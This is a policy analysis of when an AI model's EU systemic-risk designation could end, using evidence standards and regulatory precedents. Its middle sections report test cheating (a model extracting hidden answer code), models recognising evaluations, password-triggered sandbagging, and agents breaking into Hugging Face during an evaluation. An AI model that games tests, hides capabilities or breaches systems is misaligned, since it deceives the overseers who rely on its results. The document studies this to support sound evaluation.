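The European Commission treats using a model in an internal process as equivalent to putting it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Sorting customers' messages could meet the first condition, and screening applicants in the EU would probably meet the second. In either case, the company would have difficulty arguing that its duties had ended.

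A model withdrawn from the market but still used in a laboratory to write training data is a harder case. The company could argue that the Act regulates the market, which its model has left. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble partly supports this by exempting purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act's exclusion for research models applies only before they enter the market, so a company could not easily use it for a model it had already sold.

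The Commission's view that a model's lifecycle includes its use, as well as its time on the market, also supports continuing duties. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, and a provider cannot undo that by later ceasing to supply it. The Code is consistent with this view, since signatories commit to continue developing or *using* a model only if its risks are acceptable.

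The better reading is that the duties continue as long as the provider runs the model, though no court has confirmed it. This reading also makes practical sense, because a model without customers can still cause serious harm: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A company that runs its retired model only to compare old and new results could meet its duties with fairly simple precautions, but one that lets the model write code and use the internet for days without supervision should have to do much more.

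## What evidence would show that the risk has fallen?

The company in the example would have to supply evidence for each of its arguments for removal. No rule lists what a removal request must contain. Paragraph 35 of the European Commission's Guidelines describes the evidence for a rebuttal, and the Code by Samwald and colleagues sets standards for the tests that signatories run as part of their ordinary safety work. Neither is specific to declining models, but together they suggest what a convincing request would contain.

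### Building the file

The file should begin with the reason the model got the status, because that determines which later changes matter. If the Commission designated a model mainly for its 15,000 business customers, losing 14,000 of them bears directly on the decision. The model in the example has the status because of its training compute, which can't fall, so the company has to show that compute is now a poor guide to the model's capabilities. The company should still give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the number, as the Guidelines ask.

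Next, the provider should state the change it claims precisely enough for others to test. "Much safer than before" is too vague, but testers can check a claim that version 2.1 completes fewer than 5% of the tasks in a named hacking test, with 50 million tokens per attempt. The provider should choose the test and the 5% limit before it sees any results, since otherwise it could run twenty tests and report the one with the biggest drop. It should also explain what caused the change, because if a score falls and nobody knows why, the fault may be in the test. Paragraph 35 helps here by advising providers to describe their training techniques, the number of training examples and how they processed the data.

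The provider then has to list every version of the model it still has, including the one with the fewest safeguards, which is often a "helpful-only" version trained to follow instructions without refusing. The company in the example would also have to list its original model. Testing only the compressed version would show what customers can do today, but not what a thief could do with the other files on the company's servers.

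Tests before and after the change should use the same tasks, tools, token budget and scoring. A result from 2025 is a poor baseline because testers have since become better at bringing out what a model can do, so the provider should retest the old version with current methods.

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, signatories report all results relevant to a risk, explain how they ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more. These samples would be particularly useful in a removal file, because officials could see whether the model tried and failed, refused the task or ran out of tokens, and only the first suggests that it lacks the ability.

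#### Outside checks

Outside evaluators should repeat the most important tests. The Code requires them to be independent of the provider and experienced in the risk they are testing. It also requires the provider to give them adequate access and resources, and describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests.

An outside evaluator may not be fully independent. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.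 For a removal request, evaluators should be free to send their full report directly to the AI Office.

The Commission can also test the model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 rules on evaluations cover the technical means providers must use to give access and how independent experts are selected. Some providers may already have part of the evidence, since Mondaq reports that the AI Office's first information requests asked about external evaluations and monitoring after release.

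#### Parameters, users and reversal

The provider also needs to give evidence of who holds the model's parameters. Under the Code, signatories should keep a secure register of every device and location where they store parameters, and set alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. The provider can submit this register, its deletion records and an independent security review. If it claims to have deleted the original version, an auditor should check the backups too. These records are good evidence about the copies the provider knows of, but they can't rule out a theft that nobody noticed.

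To show that user numbers have fallen, the provider needs an auditor who can see its billing records and traffic over several months. Average monthly users, the measure in the Digital Services Act, would be better than registrations. The count should include people who use the model through other companies' products, and the provider should mark any estimates.

Finally, the provider should set out what would reverse its conclusion. The Code already requires signatories to list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. In a removal file, the AI Office should be able to check each condition, for example:

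- the provider gives the model a new tool or a larger token budget;
- a new testing method brings the hacking score above the 5% limit;
- average monthly users exceed 500,000 for three months;
- the provider restores the original version, or someone steals the parameters.

### Why is a low score weak evidence?

A repeatable success proves that a model can do a task, but inability is only one of many possible explanations for a failure. The provider's incentives make failures even harder to interpret. Developers usually want high scores to advertise, but a provider asking to have its model's systemic-risk status removed benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to look for the prompt or tool that would raise it.

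#### Poor elicitation

The Code requires elicitation, which is technical work to bring out the most a model can do. Signatories' elicitation must be at least as thorough as a realistic attacker could manage, and they must test the model with the kind of tools and software its customers are likely to use. This involves trying different prompts, connecting suitable tools, fine-tuning the model on the task and allowing it enough computing power.

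The token budget alone can change a test's conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models with the security company Irregular and reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

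AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or roughly 5 points per doubling. A provider that wanted a score of 5% could get it without falsifying results by stopping every attempt at 2 million tokens.

The pattern may not hold outside hacking, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest it doesn't hold for all software tasks. A provider can check by testing the model at several token budgets. If the success rate has levelled off by the largest budget, more tokens would probably not help. If it is still rising, the score at that budget is only a minimum for what the model can do.

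#### Flawed and saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, which makes it useless for measuring a decline at the top, because a model could lose some ability and still get full marks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a set of hacking tests on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses the cap to keep results comparable with older models' and accepts that it understates what newer models can do, so a provider that quoted a capped score as its model's limit would be misusing it.

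A test can also stop a model before it reaches the skill being tested. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model never finished because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

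#### Cheating

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators scored cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

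| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not published |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its answers were the same. A provider that counted cheating as success when it tested its old version and as failure when it tested the new one could report a large decline that never happened. Counting cheating as failure may also hide a skill that worries regulators, because a model that exploits flaws in its test environment has shown some ability to hack.

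METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its finding of low risk partly on a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and also on the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. A removal file should also combine several kinds of evidence.

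#### Models that recognise tests

A model might also do worse in a test because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests without being asked, or whether they change their behaviour when they do.

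Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested.

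That evaluator was studying behaviour. In a test of ability, the corresponding danger is sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, examined whether people could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two from transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly labelled all three of the other models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

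Training was much better at restoring hidden ability. After training on a single correct example from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some honest models also improved, so the method could not reliably identify sandbaggers. That matters less in a removal request, because the Commission needs to know how much the model can do, whatever the reason for its first low score. The provider would need an example for each test, since training on other tasks did not restore the hidden ability.

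Taylor and colleagues warn that password-trained models may be easier to restore than models that hide their ability strategically. They also note that shallow unlearning could accidentally create hidden underperformance, so a provider could submit a misleadingly low score without meaning to deceive anyone.

### How many attempts are enough?

Even a well-designed test can mislead if testers run it too few times. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and fails them all. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

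(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A provider that reports ten failures has therefore shown only that the success rate is probably below 26%. If the rate were 26%, an attacker who tried five times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is probably below 5%, the provider needs 59 failures in a row, or no more than one success in 93 attempts. The tasks also have to vary, because 300 failures at one task are weak evidence about a different one. Trying each of 200 tasks five times gives a more reliable result for those tasks, but it still covers only 200 tasks.

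Small samples leave just as much uncertainty when the model sometimes succeeds. In April, AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also reported that the model completed 22 steps on average. This average reflects near misses, which a count of full successes ignores. A model that averaged 30 steps but never finished would be almost as concerning as one that sometimes finished.

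In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A provider should therefore identify the exact checkpoint it tested and test again after every update.

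To show a decline, the provider has to compare two rates. Suppose the old version solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks, or 60%, and the new version solves 90 of a different 200, or 45%. The 95% interval for the difference is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.15 ± 0.097,

so the true fall is probably between 5 and 25 points. The provider can be fairly confident that the score fell, but not that it fell by much.

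It would get a more precise answer by giving both versions the same 200 tasks. Suppose the old version alone solves 38 of them, the new version alone solves 8, and the two get the same result on the rest. The fall is still 15 points, but the interval narrows to about 9 to 21. Using the same tasks also rules out a harder second set as the cause of the fall.

A model may still be dangerous after a clear decline, since one that solves 45% of hacking tasks is still good at hacking. The provider should therefore report an upper limit on the remaining ability as well as the size of the fall. These calculations also account only for random error. If every attempt stopped at 2 million tokens, even 300 failures would not show whether the model could succeed with more.

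### Assessing the company's file

Suppose the company in the example submits a file with its notification in early 2027. It has stored the model's parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 and added a filter that blocks answers about hacking and virology. The number of users has fallen from 1 million to 100,000.

| Claim | Evidence in the file | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The model is smaller | It takes up 75% less memory | Irrelevant |
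| It is worse at hacking | Its score fell from 60% to 45% on two different sets of 200 tasks, with 2 million tokens per attempt | Weak |
| It no longer gives dangerous help | With the filter on, it failed ten out of ten attempts to write an exploit | Irrelevant to capability, and weak as evidence about the filter |
| It has 90% fewer users | The company's own count of registered accounts | Strong for bias if an auditor confirms it, but weak for weapons and hacking |

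A smaller file is no evidence of lost ability, and it makes a stolen copy cheaper to run.

The hacking result looks better, but the company used different tasks for each version, a small token budget and no fine-tuning. Compression to 4 bits usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, so a fall of 15 points is surprising. The most likely explanations are that the second set of tasks was harder or that something went wrong with the test. The company has also kept its original model, which still scores 60%. However well it tested the compressed version, it would have to delete the original, and prove it had done so, to remove that risk.

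The third claim fails regardless of the test results, because the Commission does not accept filters as grounds for removal. The company would need far more than ten attempts, made by testers trying to get past the filter, even to show that the filter helps it meet its duties under Article 55.

The fall in users is the company's most useful evidence, provided that an auditor confirms the figures and none of the remaining accounts belongs to a product with millions of users of its own. For weapons and hacking risks, the company would also have to show which users left and which stayed.

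The file also leaves out what may be the company's best argument, that newer models have overtaken its own. The company should compare its original model with the current leading models, using the same tasks and budgets, on each dangerous skill as well as general ability. A hacking score of 60% would support the argument much more if the leading models scored 98% than if they scored 65%.

The file also lacks tests on biology, manipulation and loss of control; results without the filter; an outside evaluator's report; a register of copies; and a list of reversal conditions. It is reasonable support for monitoring bias less, but not for removing the model's systemic-risk status.

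### Can a small provider meet this standard?

A small provider could object that only a large company can assemble such a file, because it would have to pay for outside evaluators, auditors, a security review and specialists in biology and hacking. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators include a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years' work in the field. The providers that have lost the most business could be the least able to afford such people, and so to prove that their models have declined. They would then keep paying for safety work that might no longer be necessary.

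The cost of computing is not the main obstacle. Suppose the company gave both versions of its model the same 200 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 2,000 attempts. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with that budget, and always less than $60, so the whole test might cost $20,000 and should stay below $120,000. Either sum is small for a company that could pay for 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but it could be a heavier burden for the provider of a designated model trained with much less compute.

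Expert time costs more, particularly in biology. The Code's list of evaluation methods includes human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Such a study needs volunteers, supervisors and sometimes a laboratory, which a larger token budget cannot replace.

The Code lets small companies put less detail in their reports to the AI Office and ask the Office for support or resources when they arrange outside evaluations. Samwald and colleagues also encourage providers to share testing methods and infrastructure. These provisions concern the ordinary duties of signatories, but the AI Office could offer the same help to a provider that seeks removal.

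A provider can also limit its costs by testing in stages. If it claims a success rate below 5% and plans 93 attempts, it can stop at the second success, because the claim has then failed. Only a provider whose model passes the inexpensive tests would need to pay for an uplift study. A narrower request also needs less evidence. For example, a company that wants only to reduce its monitoring for bias can submit audited user numbers without evidence about biology.

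In a promising case, it may be best for the Commission to run the decisive tests itself, with independent experts. The public would then pay part of the cost, but a company that benefits from a low score would no longer run the tests.

The Commission still shouldn't accept ten attempts instead of 300 just because a provider is small, since a stolen model is equally useful to an attacker whatever the size of the company it came from. But it shouldn't demand certainty either, since no provider can prove that nobody has secretly copied its parameters. It would be fairer to publish the limits it will accept for each risk, such as a maximum success rate at a stated token budget, so that a small provider can work out whether a request is worth the money before hiring anyone.

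## How have other laws ended similar designations, and what do they teach?

Other laws already include published limits of this kind, at least for things that officials can count. Two EU laws end a designation when a service has too few users, and a US law lets regulators end the designation of large financial companies that no longer threaten the economy. Regulators have released a company that had sold more than half its assets, but also one that had grown.

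### Online platforms: a full year below the threshold

Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission must end the designation of a very large platform or search engine once the service has stayed below 45 million average monthly EU users for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company. A newly designated service gets the same four months to prepare, so ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

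The Commission applied the one-year rule to Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site that it had designated in December 2023. It announced the end of the designation on 27 May 2025, about 17 months later. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*, Stripchat kept the general duties that apply to smaller platforms, including the protection of minors, and Cyprus's broadcasting regulator took over its supervision. When a model loses systemic-risk status, fewer safeguards remain, because its provider's other duties involve documents rather than safety.

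The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Stripchat and three other sites the same day it ended Stripchat's designation, according to its *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (2025). Losing the designation therefore did not end the Commission's scrutiny of the site. An AI provider should likewise remain answerable for anything it did wrong while its model had systemic-risk status.

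A full year below the threshold is good evidence that the fall in users is lasting. But the wait also prolongs any designation that was a mistake. Stripchat's operator asked EU judges to annul the 2023 decision, arguing that new data showed the site had never had enough users, according to MLex. If the operator is right, the site spent all 17 months on the list by mistake. Even a count of users can be disputed in court, though it is much simpler than a test of a model's abilities.

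### Gatekeepers: Facebook Marketplace

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services are important gateways between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a service is such a gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission designated Meta on 5 September 2023 for several services, including Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods.

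On 5 March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to end Marketplace's designation. It argued that it had taken business users off the service and that only consumers now traded there. Hirst (2025) reports that Meta had removed more than 150,000 EU sellers shortly before the request. According to a document published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission agreed on 23 April 2025 after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. The decision took more than 13 months, even though it depended mainly on the number of business users.

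This is the closest precedent for the argument that restricting a model's uses should count. Meta chose the restriction, and the Commission gave it credit. But Meta had done more than rewrite its terms. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission relied on Meta's extra enforcement and continued monitoring for business sellers.

The Digital Markets Act counts business users, and the restriction also reduced their number, so Marketplace was no longer a gateway for many businesses. The precedent would therefore help a provider much more if the Commission designated its model because it had many business customers than if the model has the status because of its capabilities.

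#### The original designation was unlawful

In June 2026 the General Court annulled the 2023 gatekeeper designation of Meta's Marketplace but upheld the one for its chat service, Messenger. According to PPC Land's *EU court kills Meta's Marketplace gatekeeper status but keeps Messenger*, the Commission had counted anyone with at least 28 listings in one category in a month as a business user, if at least 80% of their listings were in that category. But Meta had capped listings at 20 a month in July 2023, so nobody could reach 28. Meta told the Commission about the cap before the designation.

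The ruling made little practical difference because the Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list (Euronews, 2026), but it may matter more to AI providers. The Commission had found that Meta's arguments did not "manifestly" call the presumption into question (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), and it uses the same word for rebuttals in its AI Guidelines. The case suggests that even under this strict test, the Commission cannot rely on a measure that the company's own changes have made useless.

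### Financial companies: four ways out

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main financial regulators. The council can designate a nonbank financial company if its collapse, or the scale and nature of its activities, could threaten the US economy. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and applies stricter rules.

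The Oversight Council must review each designation at least once a year. It must end the designation if two-thirds of its serving members, including the chair, decide that the company no longer meets the legal standard. The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and none of them was still designated by October 2018.

#### GE Capital: a smaller and different company

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, had been the largest US issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. The Financial Stability Oversight Council feared that if GE Capital got into trouble, investors would stop lending to it and then to others. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) compared GE Capital's finances before and after.

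| Measure | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper outstanding | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |
| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Under 0.1% |

GE Capital had sold about $272 billion of assets since 2012, and its total assets had fallen by more than half. It no longer owned a US bank or lent to US consumers. On 31 March 2016 it asked the Oversight Council to rescind its designation, and the Council agreed on 28 June. The decision was unanimous, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

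Two features of the decision would suit AI models. First, the Oversight Council examined what had changed in each of the three ways it had said the company's collapse could spread: losses to its lenders, forced sales of its assets and the loss of services that customers needed. Second, it ended the designation even though it acknowledged that GE Capital was still complex and could be hard to wind up.

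The process took longer than the three months between GE Capital's request and its release. The company had been discussing its plans with officials since early 2015, and the Oversight Council had already completed two annual reviews without releasing it. A provider that plans to withdraw a model could also save time by talking to the AI Office before it acts.

#### AIG: a smaller change and a divided vote

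The Financial Stability Oversight Council ended its designation of the insurer AIG on 29 September 2017 by six votes to three, according to Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). AIG had shrunk by only about 10% since its designation, but its riskier activities had fallen much more. Christopher Giancarlo, who chaired the derivatives regulator, pointed out in a statement published by the Council that AIG's net derivatives liabilities had fallen from $4 billion to $2 billion. Its liabilities from lending securities had fallen from $8.2 billion to $2.4 billion.

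Three members dissented, for different reasons:

- Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the agency that insures bank deposits, argued that customers could still withdraw large sums from AIG at short notice. This had been a main reason for the designation, and AIG's life insurance and annuity business had grown.
- Richard Cordray, the director of the consumer finance regulator, argued that AIG had shrunk because its business model "blew up", whereas GE Capital had reduced its risks deliberately.
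- Melvin Watt, the director of the housing finance regulator, objected that nobody had examined whether AIG's activities could threaten the economy even if the company stayed solvent.

Gruenberg's objection is the most relevant to AI, because a model can also lose customers but keep the skill that made it dangerous. Cordray's is less persuasive. A smaller company poses less risk whether or not it meant to shrink, although a deliberate change may be more likely to last. Watt's objection would apply if a regulator removed a model's systemic-risk status after testing its biological and hacking skills without considering loss of control.

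The members even disagreed about whether six votes were enough. The Oversight Council had ten voting members, but one had recused himself, so six votes were two-thirds of the remaining nine but only 60% of all ten. *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight* (Tracy, 2017) reports Watt's complaint that the chair had decided the question himself and then had a simple majority confirm it.

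#### Prudential: a larger company and a new analysis

The Financial Stability Oversight Council ended the insurer Prudential's designation in October 2018, after five years, even though the company had grown. The Council's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) puts Prudential's total assets at $832 billion, up 17% since 2012. Prudential had less debt relative to its own funds and held more assets that it could sell quickly. But the main reason for its release was a new, lower estimate of how many customers would withdraw their money in a crisis. With fewer withdrawals, Prudential would have to sell fewer assets in a hurry, so it would do less damage to markets.

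The vote was unanimous, but Kress's *The Last SIFI* strongly criticises the reasoning. It argues that the Oversight Council broke its own procedures, which call for reviews to focus on material changes in the company or its markets. In Kress's view, the Council had simply changed its mind about its 2013 decision. The paper also criticises the evidence for the new estimate. Some of it came from AIG's customers in 2008, many of whom may have stayed only because the US government had rescued AIG. The estimate also drew on the failures of much smaller insurers in the early 1990s, when markets were calm.

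Kress's best example is the Oversight Council's inconsistent use of SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a company would lack after a severe fall in markets. In 2017 the Council cited AIG's low SRISK as a reason to release it. A year later, when Prudential had the third-highest SRISK of any US financial company, the Council dismissed the measure as unsuitable for insurers. Changing the standard from one company to the next makes it look as if the regulator chose the result first.

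If the 2013 estimate was wrong, releasing the company from costly supervision made sense. Watt, who had opposed releasing AIG, voted for this release, but in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2018) he repeated his objection that the Oversight Council had applied only one of its two tests. Outsiders had little chance of checking the new estimate, however, because the published explanation contained nearly 700 redactions, according to Money and Banking's *Taking the Sock out of FSOC* (2018).

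#### MetLife: a win in court

In March 2016, the US District Court for the District of Columbia overturned the designation of MetLife, another insurer. *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) found that the Oversight Council had ignored or abandoned two definitions in its own guidance without explaining why. The court also faulted it for ignoring what the designation would cost MetLife. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* summarises the court's reasoning that, without knowing the cost, the Oversight Council could not know whether the designation did more harm than good. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018 after a change of administration.

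The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, but they also require officials to give reasons and avoid disproportionate burdens. If the Commission departed from its AI Guidelines when refusing to remove a model's systemic-risk status, it would have to explain why.

#### Comparing the results

| Designation | How long it lasted | Main reason it ended | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripchat | About 17 months | A year below 45 million users | European Commission |
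| Facebook Marketplace | Over 19 months | Fewer than 10,000 business users | European Commission |
| MetLife | About 15 months | Errors in the designation | US court |
| GE Capital | Almost 3 years | Assets down by more than half | Unanimous vote |
| AIG | Over 4 years | Lower exposures, and a new analysis | 6–3 vote |
| Prudential | About 5 years | A new analysis, despite 17% more assets | Unanimous vote |

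The releases of Stripchat and GE Capital were the least disputed, and they followed large or lasting changes in something officials could count. AIG and Prudential were harder cases because the Oversight Council relied partly on predicting how people would behave in a crisis.

None of the four financial companies has caused a crisis since its release, but this is weak evidence that the decisions were right. If releasing Prudential had added a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of eight years without a disaster would still be 0.99^8, or about 92%. Likewise, a few years without a disaster after an AI model loses its systemic-risk status won't prove that the removal was safe.

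### Frontier AI laws that depend on revenue

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI tie some of a developer's duties to its revenue, and no official has to decide when those duties end.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

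Suppose a developer with a frontier model had revenue of $600 million in 2026, $450 million in 2027 and $520 million in 2028.

| Year | Revenue in the previous year | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $600 million | Yes |
| 2028 | $450 million | No |
| 2029 | $520 million | Yes |

The developer would be free of the framework duty in 2028 and have it again in 2029, even if its model had not changed. It would still have to report incidents in 2028, because it would still have trained a frontier model. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so the remaining duties would be harder to enforce.

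New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under this law too, a fall in sales can reduce a developer's duties even if its model remains as capable.

Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who can afford the work. It is easy to audit, and it spares a small laboratory from duties designed for a company with thousands of staff. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a failing company may have less money for security and more reason to cut corners. These laws therefore support reducing paperwork for a provider in decline, but not removing a model's systemic-risk status. The comparison would not help the company in the example anyway, because neither state law would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

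### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The precedents are useful because the regulators faced a similar problem. They had imposed extra duties on a few companies based on an approximate measure, and later had to decide whether the original reason still applied. The companies also had more information than the regulators and a strong interest in being released from those duties.

However, officials cannot count a model's capabilities as they could count GE Capital's assets or Marketplace's sellers, and test scores can understate those capabilities. A decision to remove a model's systemic-risk status will therefore usually resemble the disputed Prudential decision more than the straightforward GE Capital one.

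A financial company also gives up what it sells. GE Capital's largest sale, of the consumer lender Synchrony, removed $87 billion of assets from its books. But a provider that sells access to a model or licenses a copy keeps the original. Even if the provider's business shrinks, the model stays the same and a thief could still copy it.

The cases also differ in how quickly the change could be reversed. GE Capital would have needed years to buy back $272 billion of assets, and regulators would have noticed. A provider can reconnect a model to the internet or reopen it to the public within hours. Marketplace is a closer comparison, because Meta could have lifted its listing cap almost as easily.

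One idea from finance does transfer well. In deciding whether a company's collapse could threaten the economy, the Oversight Council assumed that the collapse would happen when other financial companies were also under stress and the economy was weak. The Commission could similarly assume that a skilled attacker has obtained a model's parameters and removed its safeguards. A provider would then get no credit for conditions that could disappear in an emergency.

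### Design choices for a removal decision

#### How long should a decline last?

The Digital Services Act ends a platform's designation when its user numbers have stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. This is a good rule to copy for claims that an AI model has lost users. The AI Act instead lets a provider request reassessment six months after designation, however recent the decline. A provider could in principle lose its customers in month five and request reassessment in month six.

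A waiting period is less useful for claims about capabilities, because a model's parameters do not change from month to month as its number of users can. It still has some value because testers get better at bringing out a model's abilities, so a result that holds up after another six months of attempts is more convincing. A delay makes little sense when the provider has deleted every copy, since the model cannot be restored.

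#### Should the threshold for leaving be lower?

If a model gains and loses its status at the same threshold, small changes can switch its duties on and off. Suppose the Commission designated models with more than 10 million users, and one model had 10.2 million users in the first count, 9.8 million in the second and 10.1 million in the third. With a single threshold, its status could change twice. If it lost the status only after falling below 7 million users, it would stay designated throughout.

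Neither of the EU platform laws sets a lower threshold for ending a designation than for making one, but the Digital Services Act's one-year rule has a similar effect. The US two-thirds vote requirement also favours keeping a designation when members are unsure.

The gap between the capability thresholds for giving and removing the status should be at least as wide as the measurement error. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers nine points on its index. If the Commission gave the status to models within 10 points of the best one, it could limit removal to models at least 20 points behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would meet that threshold, since it was 25 points behind by September 2026, but its provider would still have to test it separately for dangerous skills.

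The main objection is fairness. A model with 8 million users would keep the status if it once had 12 million, while a rival with the same 8 million users would never have gained it. This difference is easier to defend if the gap between the thresholds for gaining and losing the status is small and is meant to allow for error or short-term changes. A very wide gap would penalize past success.

#### Should better analysis count as a change?

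Prudential's release raises the question of whether a designation should end when new evidence weakens the case for it but the model has not changed. The Commission will probably face this question. Suppose it designates a model in 2027 because testers believe the model can help an amateur make a virus. In 2028, a better study finds that volunteers using the model do no better than those using a search engine.

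Kress would object to a review that only corrects an old judgment. Article 52(5) may allow one, because a new study is arguably a reason that has arisen since the designation. Keeping the duties would be unreasonable after good evidence has shown that the danger never existed.

The Commission should accept such evidence only if it says openly that it is correcting its earlier assessment, rather than describing the result as a decline in the model. It should also then use the same method for other models, even when the result is unwelcome. The Oversight Council's treatment of SRISK shows how quickly a regulator loses credibility when it doesn't meet these conditions.

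#### What should happen after removal?

Money and Banking warned that little would stop the released financial companies from building up dangerous risks again. The US law lets the Oversight Council designate a company again, but only through a new procedure. An AI model's risk could return much faster than a financial company's, so the Commission needs a faster response.

The Commission could require the provider to report every six months on any conditions attached to the removal of systemic-risk status. The Marketplace decision is a helpful precedent because the Commission took Meta's continued monitoring into account.

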